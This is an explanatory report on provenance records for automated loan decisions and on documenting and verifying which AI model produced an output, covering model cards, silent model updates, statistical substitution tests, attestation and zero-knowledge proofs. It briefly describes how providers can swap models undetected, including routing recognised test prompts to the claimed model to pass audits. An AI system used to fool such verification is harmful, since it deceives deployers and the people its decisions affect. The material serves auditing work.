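Organisations log their systems in different formats, which makes it hard to trace a figure between organisations. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a common vocabulary for such records, called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a score or a trained model. An activity, such as a scoring run, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears some responsibility for what happened.

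Seven basic links connect them.

| Link | What it connects | Marta's application |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | An entity and the activity that produced it | The scoring run produced the score of 0.41 |
| Usage | An activity and an entity it drew on | The scoring run used the income figure |
| Communication | Two activities, when one uses something the other produced | The officer's review used the result of the scoring run |
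| Derivation | An entity and an earlier one that shaped it | The annual income of £16,800 comes from the monthly figure of £1,400 |
| Attribution | An entity and the agent responsible for it | The monthly figure came from the credit bureau |
| Association | An activity and an agent responsible for it | Officer 27 carried out the review |
| Delegation | Two agents, when one acts for the other | Officer 27 acted for the lender, which keeps some of the responsibility |

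The links describe only what happened, but a lender can add its intended procedure as a separate entity, which PROV calls a plan. If the plan requires officers to open the applicant's credit file and the review contains no link to that file, anyone comparing the two can see that the officer skipped a step.

The "fixed aspects" of an entity matter because a thing can count as a different entity when they change. W3C gives the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge, which can count as one entity before the journey and another after it. Likewise, Marta's credit file on 17 March and the same file after a correction are different entities. If the lender stores only a link to her file, it will lose the £1,400 figure when the bureau corrects it, and with that figure the best evidence of why it refused her.

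PROV also separates using something from being influenced by it. A painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas, and W3C would not normally say the painting derives from that paint. Similarly, a link between the scoring run and Marta's income does not prove that the income lowered her score. To find out, the lender has to rerun version 3.2 with an income of £2,100. Her score rises from 0.41 to 0.48, which shows that the income mattered.

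*The PROV Data Model* describes provenance "as asserted", so a PROV record is someone's claim about what happened, and using the format does not make that claim true.

### What each field can expose

The lender's record of Marta's application might look like this, without the technical notation. During the first month of version 3.2, the lender also scored every application with version 3.1 so that it could compare the two versions.

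| Field | Entry | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Arden Analytics built the system; Northfield Loans used it | Marta has complained to a firm that cannot change the decision |
| Request and outcome | £6,000 loan; refused on 17 March at 14:04 | The lender assessed a different amount from the one she asked for |
| Score and minimum | 0.41; minimum of 0.45 under lending policy 8 | The software applied a minimum that differs from the policy |
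| Version | 3.2, in use since 3 March | A known fault in this version affected her |
| Comparison | 0.47 on version 3.1, with the same inputs and minimum | The recent change turned an approval into a refusal |
| Income | £1,400 a month, from Beacon Credit Bureau, last updated in May 2024 | The figure is false or out of date |
| Calculation | £1,400 × 12 = £16,800 a year | The arithmetic does not suit her pattern of earnings |
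| Debts | One credit card, £900, from the same bureau | The debt belongs to someone else |
| Review | Officer 27 opened the score at 14:03 and confirmed it at 14:04 without opening the credit file | The review was a formality |

Some of these faults have occurred in real systems, as with RisCanvi's mismatched thresholds and Robodebt's averaged incomes.

Version 3.1 would have approved Marta, but that does not mean version 3.2 is faulty. The developer may have replaced 3.1 because too many of the people it approved failed to repay. IF's *Model provenance*, a short guide for designers, recommends letting people retrace how a model has changed, and warns that returning to an earlier version can bring back poorer performance or safety problems. The minimum also has to appear beside each score, because two versions may not use the same scale. If the minimum for version 3.1 had been 0.50, a score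 of 0.47 would have led to a refusal too.

The lender can learn more about the new version from many records than from Marta's alone. It could search for everyone whom version 3.2 refused and version 3.1 would have approved. Suppose it finds 60 people, and 50 of them have income figures more than a year old, although such figures are rare among its other applicants. That would suggest version 3.2 handles old figures badly. Correcting Marta's income would get her the loan but leave the other 49 refused, much as overturning individual debts left the Robodebt formula in place.

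### A notice drawn from the record

Most applicants would not want to read the whole record. The lender could use it to write something shorter:

> We have refused your application for a loan of £6,000. Software from Arden Analytics scored your application 0.41, and we lend to people who score at least 0.45. A member of our staff confirmed the refusal but did not open your credit file. The score used a monthly income of £1,400, which came from Beacon Credit Bureau and was last updated by them in May 2024. If this figure is wrong, you can send us a recent payslip and we will score your application again. We started using the current version of the software on 3 March. The previous version would have given you 0.47. You can ask our lending review team to reconsider. Someone who took no part in this decision will look at your file and reply within 14 days. You can also ask for a list of all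 the information we used.

The income figure is the most useful part of the notice because Marta can check it against her payslip without knowing anything about scoring models. The sentence about the previous version gives her a reason to ask questions, but she cannot judge whether the change was a good one. A regulator or consumer group with many such notices could make more use of that sentence.

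A real lender might well resist printing that sentence, or the one about the unopened file, because both invite complaints. The lender also has to choose which inputs to mention. If it prints only Marta's income, and the debt it used belongs to someone else, she won't notice the mistake, so she needs to be able to get the full list of inputs.

### Tracing a figure through several organisations

Northfield's record shows that the income came from the bureau, but not how the bureau got it. Singh and colleagues say that organisations generally lose track of data once it crosses a technical or organisational boundary. They propose decision provenance as a way to link the records on either side.

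Suppose the bureau's record shows that the £1,400 came from Marta's store card application in May 2024, before she changed jobs. The error arose because nobody considered the figure's age. It was right at the time, so neither Marta nor the shop made a mistake. Northfield could have prevented the error with a rule that stops the scoring run when an income figure is more than a year old. Singh and colleagues suggest using provenance to screen out expired data in this way.

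Their proposal also covers what happens after a decision. The bureau may have sent the same figure to an insurer and a phone company, and a record of where it went would let the bureau correct it there too. Otherwise Marta would have to find each error separately, probably after another refusal.

Software can capture these records in two ways. In "disclosed" provenance, programmers write the scoring program to save particular facts, such as the source and date of each income figure. The record is short and readable but omits anything the programmers did not anticipate. In "observed" provenance, the operating system or platform logs data moving between programs, whether or not the programmers planned for it. The log might show that officer 27 copied Marta's file into a spreadsheet of his own, but someone would have to find that entry among an enormous number of routine ones. Singh and colleagues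 expect most organisations to need both.

The harder problem is that each company would probably keep its own part of the chain. They would have to use compatible formats, agree on who may search the records, and trust each other's entries. A record that shows who was at fault can be expensive for the company that keeps it, but it can also clear a company that did nothing wrong. Singh and colleagues proposed an approach but did not test it on a working chain of lenders and bureaus.

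### Records of how the system came to be used

Marta's record does not show why Northfield relies on a bureau for income data instead of asking applicants. Someone made that choice long before she applied. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that an organisation should also record such choices, so that others can review the whole process and not only its last step. They call this quality "reviewability".

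The idea comes from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Courts there mostly review how a body reached its decision rather than whether the decision was right. For instance, they check whether the body took account of everything relevant and nothing irrelevant or factually inaccurate. A court can often do this by looking at the data that went into a model and how people used the result, without knowing how the model works. Cobbe and colleagues think the same way of examining a process would also work for private companies, though they do not want to hold companies to the legal standards for public bodies.

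They divide the process into four stages:

- Commissioning covers the purpose of the system, its purchase and any assessment of its likely effects. In Marta's case, these records might explain the decision to buy income figures from a bureau.
- Model building covers the collection and preparation of data, training and testing. Records from this stage might show whether Arden tested version 3.2 on people who had recently changed jobs.
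- Decision-making covers the system's deployment, its use and the consequences. The record of Marta's application belongs here, alongside staff training materials and operating procedures.
- Investigation covers audits and disclosures. An earlier audit might already have warned Northfield about old income figures.

Keeping everything would leave reviewers with too much to search through. Cobbe and colleagues propose that information should be relevant to its recipients, accurate, proportionate to their needs, and comprehensible to them. They also insist on recording what staff and systems actually did, since daily practice often departs from the written procedure.

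They question one idea behind notices like Marta's, that people should be expected to understand and challenge the models used to judge them. They think this is unfair, especially when people have little choice about it, and they intend their records to support designers, deployers and overseers as well as the people affected. This is a strong argument against sending Marta a technical description of the model and leaving the rest to her. It is a weaker argument against telling her which income figure the lender used, because she knows her income better than any regulator does.

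### Generating explanations automatically

A lender that refuses thousands of people cannot have someone write each notice by hand. *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-month project to see whether software could write explanations from a PROV record. Researchers at King's College London and the University of Southampton worked on it with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator.

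One demonstration used an imaginary loan company. A machine-learning model estimated the probability that a borrower would fail to repay. The system rejected applications if the estimate was above 50%, approved them if it was 20% or below, and sent the rest to a loan officer, whose decision the software simulated.

In two workshops with ICO experts, the researchers used data protection and equality law as a guide to work out what people might ask about a loan decision. They then sorted the questions into categories, wrote model answers, and used those answers to determine what the system would have to record. This approach has an advantage over logging whatever is convenient, because each recorded item helps answer a question that someone may ask.

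Eight of the 13 categories cover matters concerning the individual, such as where the data came from, whether it was accurate and up to date, and whether a human took part. The other five cover institutional matters, such as who chose the data and how often anyone checks the model's accuracy.

To answer a question, the software finds the relevant entries in the decision's record and inserts them into a template. For Marta, the resulting sentence might be "Your [income] of [£1,400] came from [Beacon Credit Bureau]". The demonstration answered questions in eight of the 13 categories in real time. The researchers left out the fairness categories because there was no agreed definition of fairness. Two institutional categories needed records of human processes outside the software.

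In one of the paper's decisions, the model estimated a 35% chance that an applicant would not repay and recommended approval, but the simulated officer rejected the application. The record lists who made the final decision and the documents that went into it, but not why the officer disagreed with the system. A real applicant would not have learned from it why they were refused.

The explanation of human involvement has a related weakness. For a reviewed application, the software generates a statement that the decision was not fully automated, because a credit officer reviewed the recommendation and based the decision on the listed documents. It could generate the same statement whether the officer read every page or clicked "confirm" in two seconds. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how to tell from a record whether human involvement was meaningful. Times and opened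 files, like those in Marta's record, would help identify the worst cases but cannot show what the officer was thinking.

The project showed that the method is technically possible. It did not test whether applicants understood the explanations, believed them or used them to find errors. It covered only one type of loan and one pipeline. The software could show applicants that certain facts never entered the model, but not whether a fact that did enter had affected the result, because the model remained a black box.

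In a later project with a credit rating agency and a local education authority, the team turned existing application logs into provenance records and used them to explain credit card refusals and school places (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, 2022). Once experts had specified the explanations, development took as little as two hours per sentence. That is little work for a sentence that thousands of people will receive, but the figure excludes the experts' work and, again, doesn't measure how the explanations affected readers.

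The researchers chose fixed sentences over generative AI because the explanations have a legal purpose and must not mislead, and language models sometimes produce false statements. Their software can still repeat a false entry from the record. Marta would read that her income was £1,400, but the sentence would also name the source, so she would know where to complain.

### The regulator's six types of explanation

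The ICO's guidance for organisations that use AI, *What goes into an explanation?*, distinguishes six types of explanation, only some of which the record of a single decision can supply.

| Type | What it explains | Where the information would come from for Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the result | Rerunning the model or another method of explaining it; her record alone is not enough |
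| Responsibility | Who developed and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review | Her record and the lender's contact details |
| Data | What data went into the decision, and what data trained the model | Her record for the first; the developer's documents for the second |
| Fairness | What the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated her equitably | A comparison with other applicants |
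| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure the system is | Tests of version 3.2 |
| Impact | The effects on individuals and society | Assessments before and after launch |

The guidance also separates explanations of the process from explanations of the outcome. A statement that the lender tests its data for accuracy explains the process, but it is little use to someone whose own data is wrong. She can act on an explanation of the outcome, such as "We used an income of £1,400 from Beacon". The ICO notes that people who know the input data can challenge a decision if some of that data was incorrect or irrelevant, or if the organisation left out something important.

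When a person plays a meaningful part in a decision, the ICO expects the organisation to explain how and why that person reached their judgment. Neither the demonstration's sentence about the credit officer nor Marta's notice gives this explanation. The guidance also suggests telling people what a reviewer will take into account and how long a review will take. These details belong in the notice even though no scoring system would log them.

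### When a record is good enough

A decision record can be useless even when every field is filled in. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes that a record should allow a reader who was not present to explain the decision, know its limits, repeat it or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. The record's description of the decision must also be true.

From these uses Brandes derives ten questions. Marta's record answers the ones about what she asked for, the material, who decided, the rule and the outcome. It does not state why the matter was open to doubt, what the refusal does not establish, what it depends on, whether anyone could repeat it, or how she could challenge it. Northfield could add all this in a few lines:

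- The case was doubtful because the two versions disagreed about her.
- The refusal does not establish that she is unreliable with money, and other lenders should not read it that way.
- It depends on the bureau's income figure being right.
- Anyone with version 3.2 and the stored inputs can repeat the score, but not the officer's judgment.
- Challenges go to the lending review team.

Software can check whether these fields are filled in, but not whether the content is any good. In tests, a data format that Brandes had earlier designed for decision records accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Stricter checks caught the empty fields but still passed a record that Brandes had deliberately falsified to describe a disputed decision as unanimous. Someone could have discovered the change only by comparing the record with a log that the decision-maker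 had not written.

A good record can also describe a bad decision. Brandes constructed a record of a decision in which the system had applied a rule to a case the rule did not cover. Because the record was complete and truthful, a reader who applied the rule to the listed evidence would get a different answer. Marta's record is useful for the same reason, since it shows the wrong income and where that figure came from.

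Brandes also examined 25 real statements that online platforms had submitted to a public EU database to explain why they restricted content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform copied the date of its decision into the content date field so that it could upload the statement, and another wrote the French word for "empty" where the facts should go. None of the statements included a way to challenge the decision, but the database has no field for this, and the versions that users receive should include it.

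This evidence is only suggestive. Brandes wrote the data format, the synthetic records and all the checks. A language model graded the statements, and Brandes then checked the grades. The decisions concerned online content, not loans, and nobody has tested whether a record of this kind helps readers challenge a decision more effectively. Still, the filler in the 25 statements is a reason not to judge notices by whether every box is filled in.

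### When a hosted language model makes the recommendation

Suppose Northfield replaces its scoring system with a hosted language model, one that runs on the supplier's computers. The model reads Marta's bank statements and recommends whether to lend. A version number and a list of inputs are no longer enough, because several other things can change the answer:

- The instructions that Northfield sends with every application are part of the system. If an employee changes "consider irregular income" to "be cautious about irregular income", the recommendations may change while the supplier's version number stays the same.
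- The system may search for documents and add passages from them to the request. The record needs the passages themselves, because the search might have found a withdrawn lending policy or another customer's statement.
- Settings can limit the length of the answer, decide which other software the model may use, and control how much its answers vary.
- The supplier may update the model behind an unchanged name, so the record needs the most exact identifier available and the time of the request. Proving which version really ran is a separate problem.

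Random variation is the least familiar of these difficulties. A language model usually picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same request can lead to different recommendations. Suppose the model would recommend refusing Marta in 60% of runs and approving her in the other 40%. Her record contains one run, in which the model recommended refusal. If she complains and a second run recommends approval, the results differ because the model has no stable answer for her, not because the record or the rerun is false.

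Northfield could discover this by running the request several times before deciding. With a 60% chance of refusal, five extra runs would all return "refuse" only about 8% of the time, so the answers would usually differ. Rarer variation is harder to find. If the model would approve her in one run out of 20, five extra runs would include no approvals 77% of the time, and Northfield would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The record should include every run. Otherwise, an officer allowed to rerun the model could do so until he liked the answer and keep only the last run.

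Settings that reduce randomness make answers more consistent, but they do not help if the supplier withdraws the model before Marta complains. Brandes's approach covers this case fairly well. The record should preserve the model's output as evidence, state who adopted it and under which rule, and identify which parts of the decision nobody can repeat. The output may include the model's stated reasons, but these are not reliable evidence of what produced the recommendation.

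### Privacy, storage and what people leave out

A record that helps Marta challenge a refusal also gathers her income, debts and a judgment about her in one place. Cobbe and colleagues warn that records like this could harm people if they leak, especially those who are already vulnerable, and that police or surveillance agencies may want them. The language model increases the risk because each request could contain months of bank statements.

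Storing less data can remove the evidence. If Northfield deletes the income figure after a month, Marta cannot later show that it was wrong. SCHUFA said it had erased OQ's disputed score before the European court ruled in her case. A correction should therefore add a new entry and mark the old one as disputed, not overwrite it. A company can also store a digital fingerprint of the data, a code that changes if anyone alters the original. This works for a long document if Marta has kept a copy. It does little to hide a monthly income, because someone could compute the fingerprints of all the plausible amounts and find the match.

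Access controls may protect people better than deletion. Marta needs her own record, the review team needs the records of people who complain, and an auditor can often work without names. Singh and colleagues note that organisations must also decide how long to keep provenance, a choice that matters most when the provenance may later serve as evidence. Legal duties to keep or delete data limit that choice.

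A record like Marta's needs a few kilobytes of storage, so a million of them would fit on a phone. Logging every movement of data on a company's computers takes far more space, and Singh and colleagues suggest summarising or compressing such logs. But a summary written before anyone has complained may omit the detail needed to investigate a complaint.

People also influence decisions in ways that no software captures. Officer 27 may have asked a colleague what she thought, or remembered a manager saying that the branch had approved too many loans that month. Singh and colleagues point out that someone has to record such thoughts and intentions by hand. Staff may not do this honestly if the record could count against them. Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners, some of whom described coworkers adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records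 in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

Northfield could require officers to write down their reasons. But if they had to do this only when they override the score, agreeing with it would be quicker, and the rule would discourage the checking it is meant to document. Requiring a reason for every decision would avoid this, though busy officers would probably start pasting in the same sentence. It might be better to ask for reasons on overrides and on a random sample of agreements, chosen before the officer opens the file.

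## How a model's training and version are documented and verified

A decision record may name version 3.2 of a scoring system, but this is of little use unless someone has documented what version 3.2 is and can show that it was the version used. Developers have standard documents for describing a model. Checking that a description matches the system in use is harder, especially when the model runs on a supplier's computers.

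### Documents that travel with a model

Timnit Gebru and her co-authors proposed datasheets for datasets, modeled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A datasheet describes a dataset's origin, contents, intended uses and gaps. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors introduced the model card, which describes a trained model's intended uses, test conditions and limitations.

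Datasheets and model cards suit readers who know some machine learning. In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University designed a one-page "model facts" label for clinicians, based on food and medicine labels. Their example described a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The label covers what the system predicts, which patients it is for, the data used to build it and its accuracy in tests. It also includes warnings about unsuitable uses.

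A bill of materials is a list of a product's parts. The idea comes from manufacturing, as *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains, and software companies adopted it to track the components in their programs. An AI bill of materials adds datasets, base models and training settings. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) distinguishes it from a model card, which mainly describes how a model behaves and what it is for. The bill sets out the model's supply chain in a form software can read. If a dataset turned out to contain false records, a company with good bills of materials could quickly find every product that depended on it.

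*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) includes a template for a cancer-risk system. The template lists the whole system as version 3.2.1 and the prediction model inside it as version 1.4.2, so a patient who asked which version was used could correctly be given either number. It also names the cancer registry dataset used to train the model, and the hardware and numerical precision used to run it.

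None of these formats is meant for the affected person. Barking Iguana's *Explaining an AI Decision to the Person It Affects*, a practitioner's blog post about an imaginary insurer, compares seven ways of documenting or explaining AI systems. By its count, five, including model cards, don't help a customer whose claim the insurer declined. Even the design studio IF thinks restoring earlier versions of a model may be most useful to professional users.

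The blog post's verdict may be slightly too harsh. The post also describes a card for an Amazon service that reads identity documents. In the card, Amazon states that the service is for US driving licences and passports and that it has not trained the service on other identification. An Australian whose licence the service misread could use that statement to argue her case, if someone showed it to her.

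Developers write model cards about their own products, and nothing automatically compares a card with the running system. An insurer might write in its card that a model only sorts claims into queues, while its software uses the model's score to reject claims.

### When the model behind a name changes

A company that uses a hosted language model names the model it wants in each request to the provider. Some names are aliases, which the provider points to a newer model from time to time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while DeepSeek's release notes recorded ten releases under that name. All nine providers examined in the paper also offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each alias currently pointed to.

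A model's behaviour can also change while its version stays the same. The provider may keep the trained model but change the instructions added to every request, the safety filters, or the rules that decide which model handles a request. It may also quantise the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory and money. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the same model can differ between hosts. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own service does not.

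Seven of the nine providers published numerical results from safety tests, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one tested. One person scored the providers, though a co-author checked the evidence. The study covers only what outsiders can see, and providers may well keep better records internally.

In the classic demonstration of changing model behaviour, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks in March and June 2023. As Facchini recounts in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), the models' answers to mathematical problems, sensitive questions and coding tasks differed widely between the two dates, and users could not tell when or how the models had changed.

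Facchini tested whether this still happens with a dated model version, using a decision about people. A language model read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Facchini sent the same 5,400 requests to one dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later.

Founders from elite universities received more money in both rounds, but their advantage shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Founders with French names had an advantage of 0.30 over those with white American names in 2025 and none in 2026. Taken together, the changes are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test. Repeating the second round five weeks later gave nearly the same results, so the larger changes probably exceed the model's usual variation.

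Their cause is unknown, and Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or replaced the model. The 2025 round also did not log which version the service reported using, so the comparison relies on the program that sent the requests. Still, a bias audit of this system from September 2025 would have poorly described how it treated founders a year later, and a founder it turned down would have had no way to find that out.

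Providers also announce model replacements in places where customers may not look. On 8 October 2026, Google announced in its changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash would now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini read the policies of six providers and hosts, which promised between zero and six months' notice. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, the provider gave three months instead of six. One of these providers was OpenAI, whose policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

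A deployer avoids most of these problems if it runs the model on its own computers, as many lenders do with conventional scoring systems. It then decides when the model changes and can keep the old version.

### Testing a model by its answers

Asking a model to identify itself is simple but unreliable. When Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, the answers revealed little more than the name of a model family or developer. Questions about a model's size or whether the provider had quantised it produced reliable answers less than 5% of the time. An instruction hidden from the user can also make one company's model output the name of another company's model.

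Software can recognise some models by their style. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier identified which model wrote a text about 98% of the time when the candidates came from different model families. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish models from their quantised versions, accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance.

Statistical tests do better because they compare many answers at once. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of a model and from a commercial service. They then measured how similar the answers were, by counting the positions at which two answers had the same token (a word or part of a word), and calculated

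distance = similarity within the trusted set + similarity within the service's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, so the distance between the sets should be close to zero. To judge whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the original ones.

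Gao and colleagues made deliberate changes, such as quantising the model, and the test caught a median of 77.4% of them with 250 answers from each side. They then applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the original. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference does not prove dishonesty, since a provider may have quantised the model or set it up incorrectly. The test was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in precision. Cai and colleagues found that it detected quantisation in smaller models less than 20% of the time.

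Honest providers also use different settings, and a test that ignores this may accuse them wrongly. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for such differences. The tester feeds each answer into a trusted copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising the choice of words is:

z = (surprise of the answer − surprise expected from this model) ÷ its standard deviation

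The tester first adjusts for "temperature", the setting that controls how much a model's word choices vary, because changing it shifts the scores of all the answers together. After this adjustment, answers from a substitute model should still stand out individually. The test flags the service if more answers have a z above 3 than an honest service would produce under any of 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

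On 26 services that appeared honest, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. The company then simulated a provider that sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the rates were 42%, 33% and 0%. The 0% result came when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, and doubling the number of requests did not help. A provider might make that kind of substitution without attracting attention.

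When TokenRhythm applied the same allowance for honest variation to Gao's test, the test caught none of the 10% substitutions. A rival method also caught none. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this method ranks each answer against about 100 from a trusted copy. TokenRhythm designed both the comparison and the winning method, so independent researchers should repeat the comparison.

All these tests need a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders can download for Llama but not for GPT or Claude. Without one, a tester can still compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change in the model can make one clearly more likely than the other. The tester sends random prompts three times each at the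 lowest temperature, keeps those whose answers vary, and sends them again later.

The method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones, and the researchers tried it on 131 services. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes another sensitive test, which can detect a single step of further training. It works only if the provider reveals token probabilities. Either method can show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. New hardware can also alter the answers.

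Such monitoring could help providers as well as customers. Chauvin and colleagues recall that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified the problem. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model.

Deception seems to be common among "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that 11 of 24 such services failed a test of the model's identity. A deployer that buys access this way may be wrong about whose model it is using, and any notice it sends would repeat the error.

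These tests assess a batch of answers, which is their main weakness for an affected person. If a provider substitutes another model in 10% of cases, a successful test shows that it mixes models, but not which model assessed her. She also cannot run the test herself because she has no access to the service. Her lender could, though Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. A dishonest provider might also recognise test prompts and send only those to the model it claims to use.

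### From a hash to a proof of inference

Stronger methods provide evidence about the model file or the calculation itself. The easiest is to use a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of the model file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. If a developer publishes the hash of the model it tested, a lender can compute the hash of its own copy and check whether they match.

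Matching hashes show that the files are, for practical purposes, identical, but not that the lender's server used that file on the day it refused someone. A hash of the model file also does not cover the minimum score or any instructions, which have to be hashed as well. One host, Replicate, already identifies each deployed version by a hash and keeps older versions available, so Abraham and Bucknall argue that the obstacle elsewhere is not mainly technical.

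A hash does not show who published it, so a developer can add a digital signature. The signature is made with a secret key that only the developer should have, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Erfan and colleagues describe a system called AIBoMGen that produces signed bills of materials during training, with hashes of the files involved. This makes it harder to falsify the training history afterwards. A developer can still sign a false statement, because a signature shows only who signed it.

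The developer could also sign a new statement and backdate it. A tamper-evident log guards against this because each entry includes a hash of the previous one. If someone changes an entry from March, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who saved the latest hash in April can then see that the log was changed. The log cannot be used to detect an entry that was false from the start or an event that someone left out. Its operator could also show different logs to different people, who would have to compare them to find out.

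Hashes, signatures and logs alone don't prove which model answered a particular request. Hardware attestation addresses this with a chip that has a protected area for running software. The chip hashes the program and model loaded there and signs the result with a key built in by the manufacturer. A customer who knows what the hash should be can check it before sending any data. Software in the protected area must also sign the answer, because otherwise the provider could pass the check and then answer from another machine.

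Cai and colleagues consider attestation promising because it slows a model down much less than the mathematical proofs described next. Attestation requires suitable chips and a provider willing to use them. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and rely on the protected area staying secure.

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets a customer check mathematically which model produced an output, without having to trust the chip it ran on. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model, a code that ties the provider to the model's exact parameters without revealing them. After processing a request, the provider computes a proof that the committed model produces this output from this input. The customer can verify the proof without seeing the model, so the model can remain a trade secret.

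Producing the proof is slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports measurements for zkLLM, an earlier system of this kind, on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters. The proof took 388.3 seconds to produce, 2.36 seconds to verify, and 183 kilobytes to store. At that speed, one machine would need about 108 hours to produce proofs for 1,000 loan recommendations. Leading commercial models are probably much larger. A conventional credit score needs far less calculation than a language model, so proving one should be much faster.

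The same paper proposes a lighter method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate results and then reveals those along one path through the model. Preparing the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds, although the proof grew to about 3.4 megabytes. The method is fast because it checks only part of the calculation, so it could miss a change elsewhere. It also reveals the part of the model that it checks.

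*NanoZK* (2026) splits the proving work by layer so that many machines can produce proofs at once. A layer is one of the repeated stages through which a language model passes its input. Each layer's proof is about 6.9 kilobytes. The reported sizes go up to a width of 768, which means the model represents each token with 768 numbers, whereas Llama-2-7B uses 4,096.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
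|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two files are the same | Who published the hash; which file ran |
| Signature | Who vouched for a file or statement | Whether the statement is true |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has quietly changed an old entry | False or missing entries |
| Hardware attestation | Which program and model a protected chip loaded | Flaws in the chip; whether the model is any good |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | This model gave this output for this input | Whether the input was true and the output correct |

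A lender could use all five methods and still wrongly refuse an applicant. If the lender gave the model an out-of-date income, a zero-knowledge proof would still confirm that the model had processed that income as designed.

Claims about training are harder to verify than claims about which model ran. A developer can hash a file named "borrowers 2015–2024" and later show that the file has not changed, but the hash would be just as valid if the file contained no records after 2019. Researchers are extending zero-knowledge proofs to training, as in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), and these proofs can tie a model to a particular dataset and training procedure. Someone still has to examine the data to learn whether the records are accurate or include enough people with irregular incomes.

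### Tracing an output to training examples

A person might also ask which training examples led to the decision about her. For a particular example, one could in principle train the model twice:

influence = output with the example − output without it

Suppose an applicant scores 0.410, but would have scored 0.412 if the developer had left out one borrower who defaulted in 2019. That borrower's record has an influence of −0.002 on the score. Retraining the model without each past borrower in turn would take far too long, so researchers estimate each record's influence from how sensitive the model is to that record. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought this technique, called influence functions, into modern machine learning in 2017. The estimates can be unreliable for large neural networks.

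Even an exact figure for a training record's influence would be difficult for an applicant to contest. The record is about someone else, and the lender could hardly show it to the applicant without breaching that person's privacy. The record may also be accurate. Each record usually has a tiny effect, so removing one is unlikely to reverse a refusal, although hundreds of similar records together may have caused it. Developers could more realistically use influence estimates to search for mislabelled records.

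For text, researchers can look for exact matches instead. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, trace a language model's output back to trillions of tokens of training text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the steps. The software splits the answer into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest run of tokens that also appears in the training text. It trims the matches so they do not cut words in half, and discards any contained in a longer one.

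In one example, the model wrote a biography of the singer Celine Dion, and the software found phrases from it, such as "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began", in the training text. A reader could open the matching documents to see whether they support the biography. The method requires access to the whole training set, which commercial developers rarely provide.

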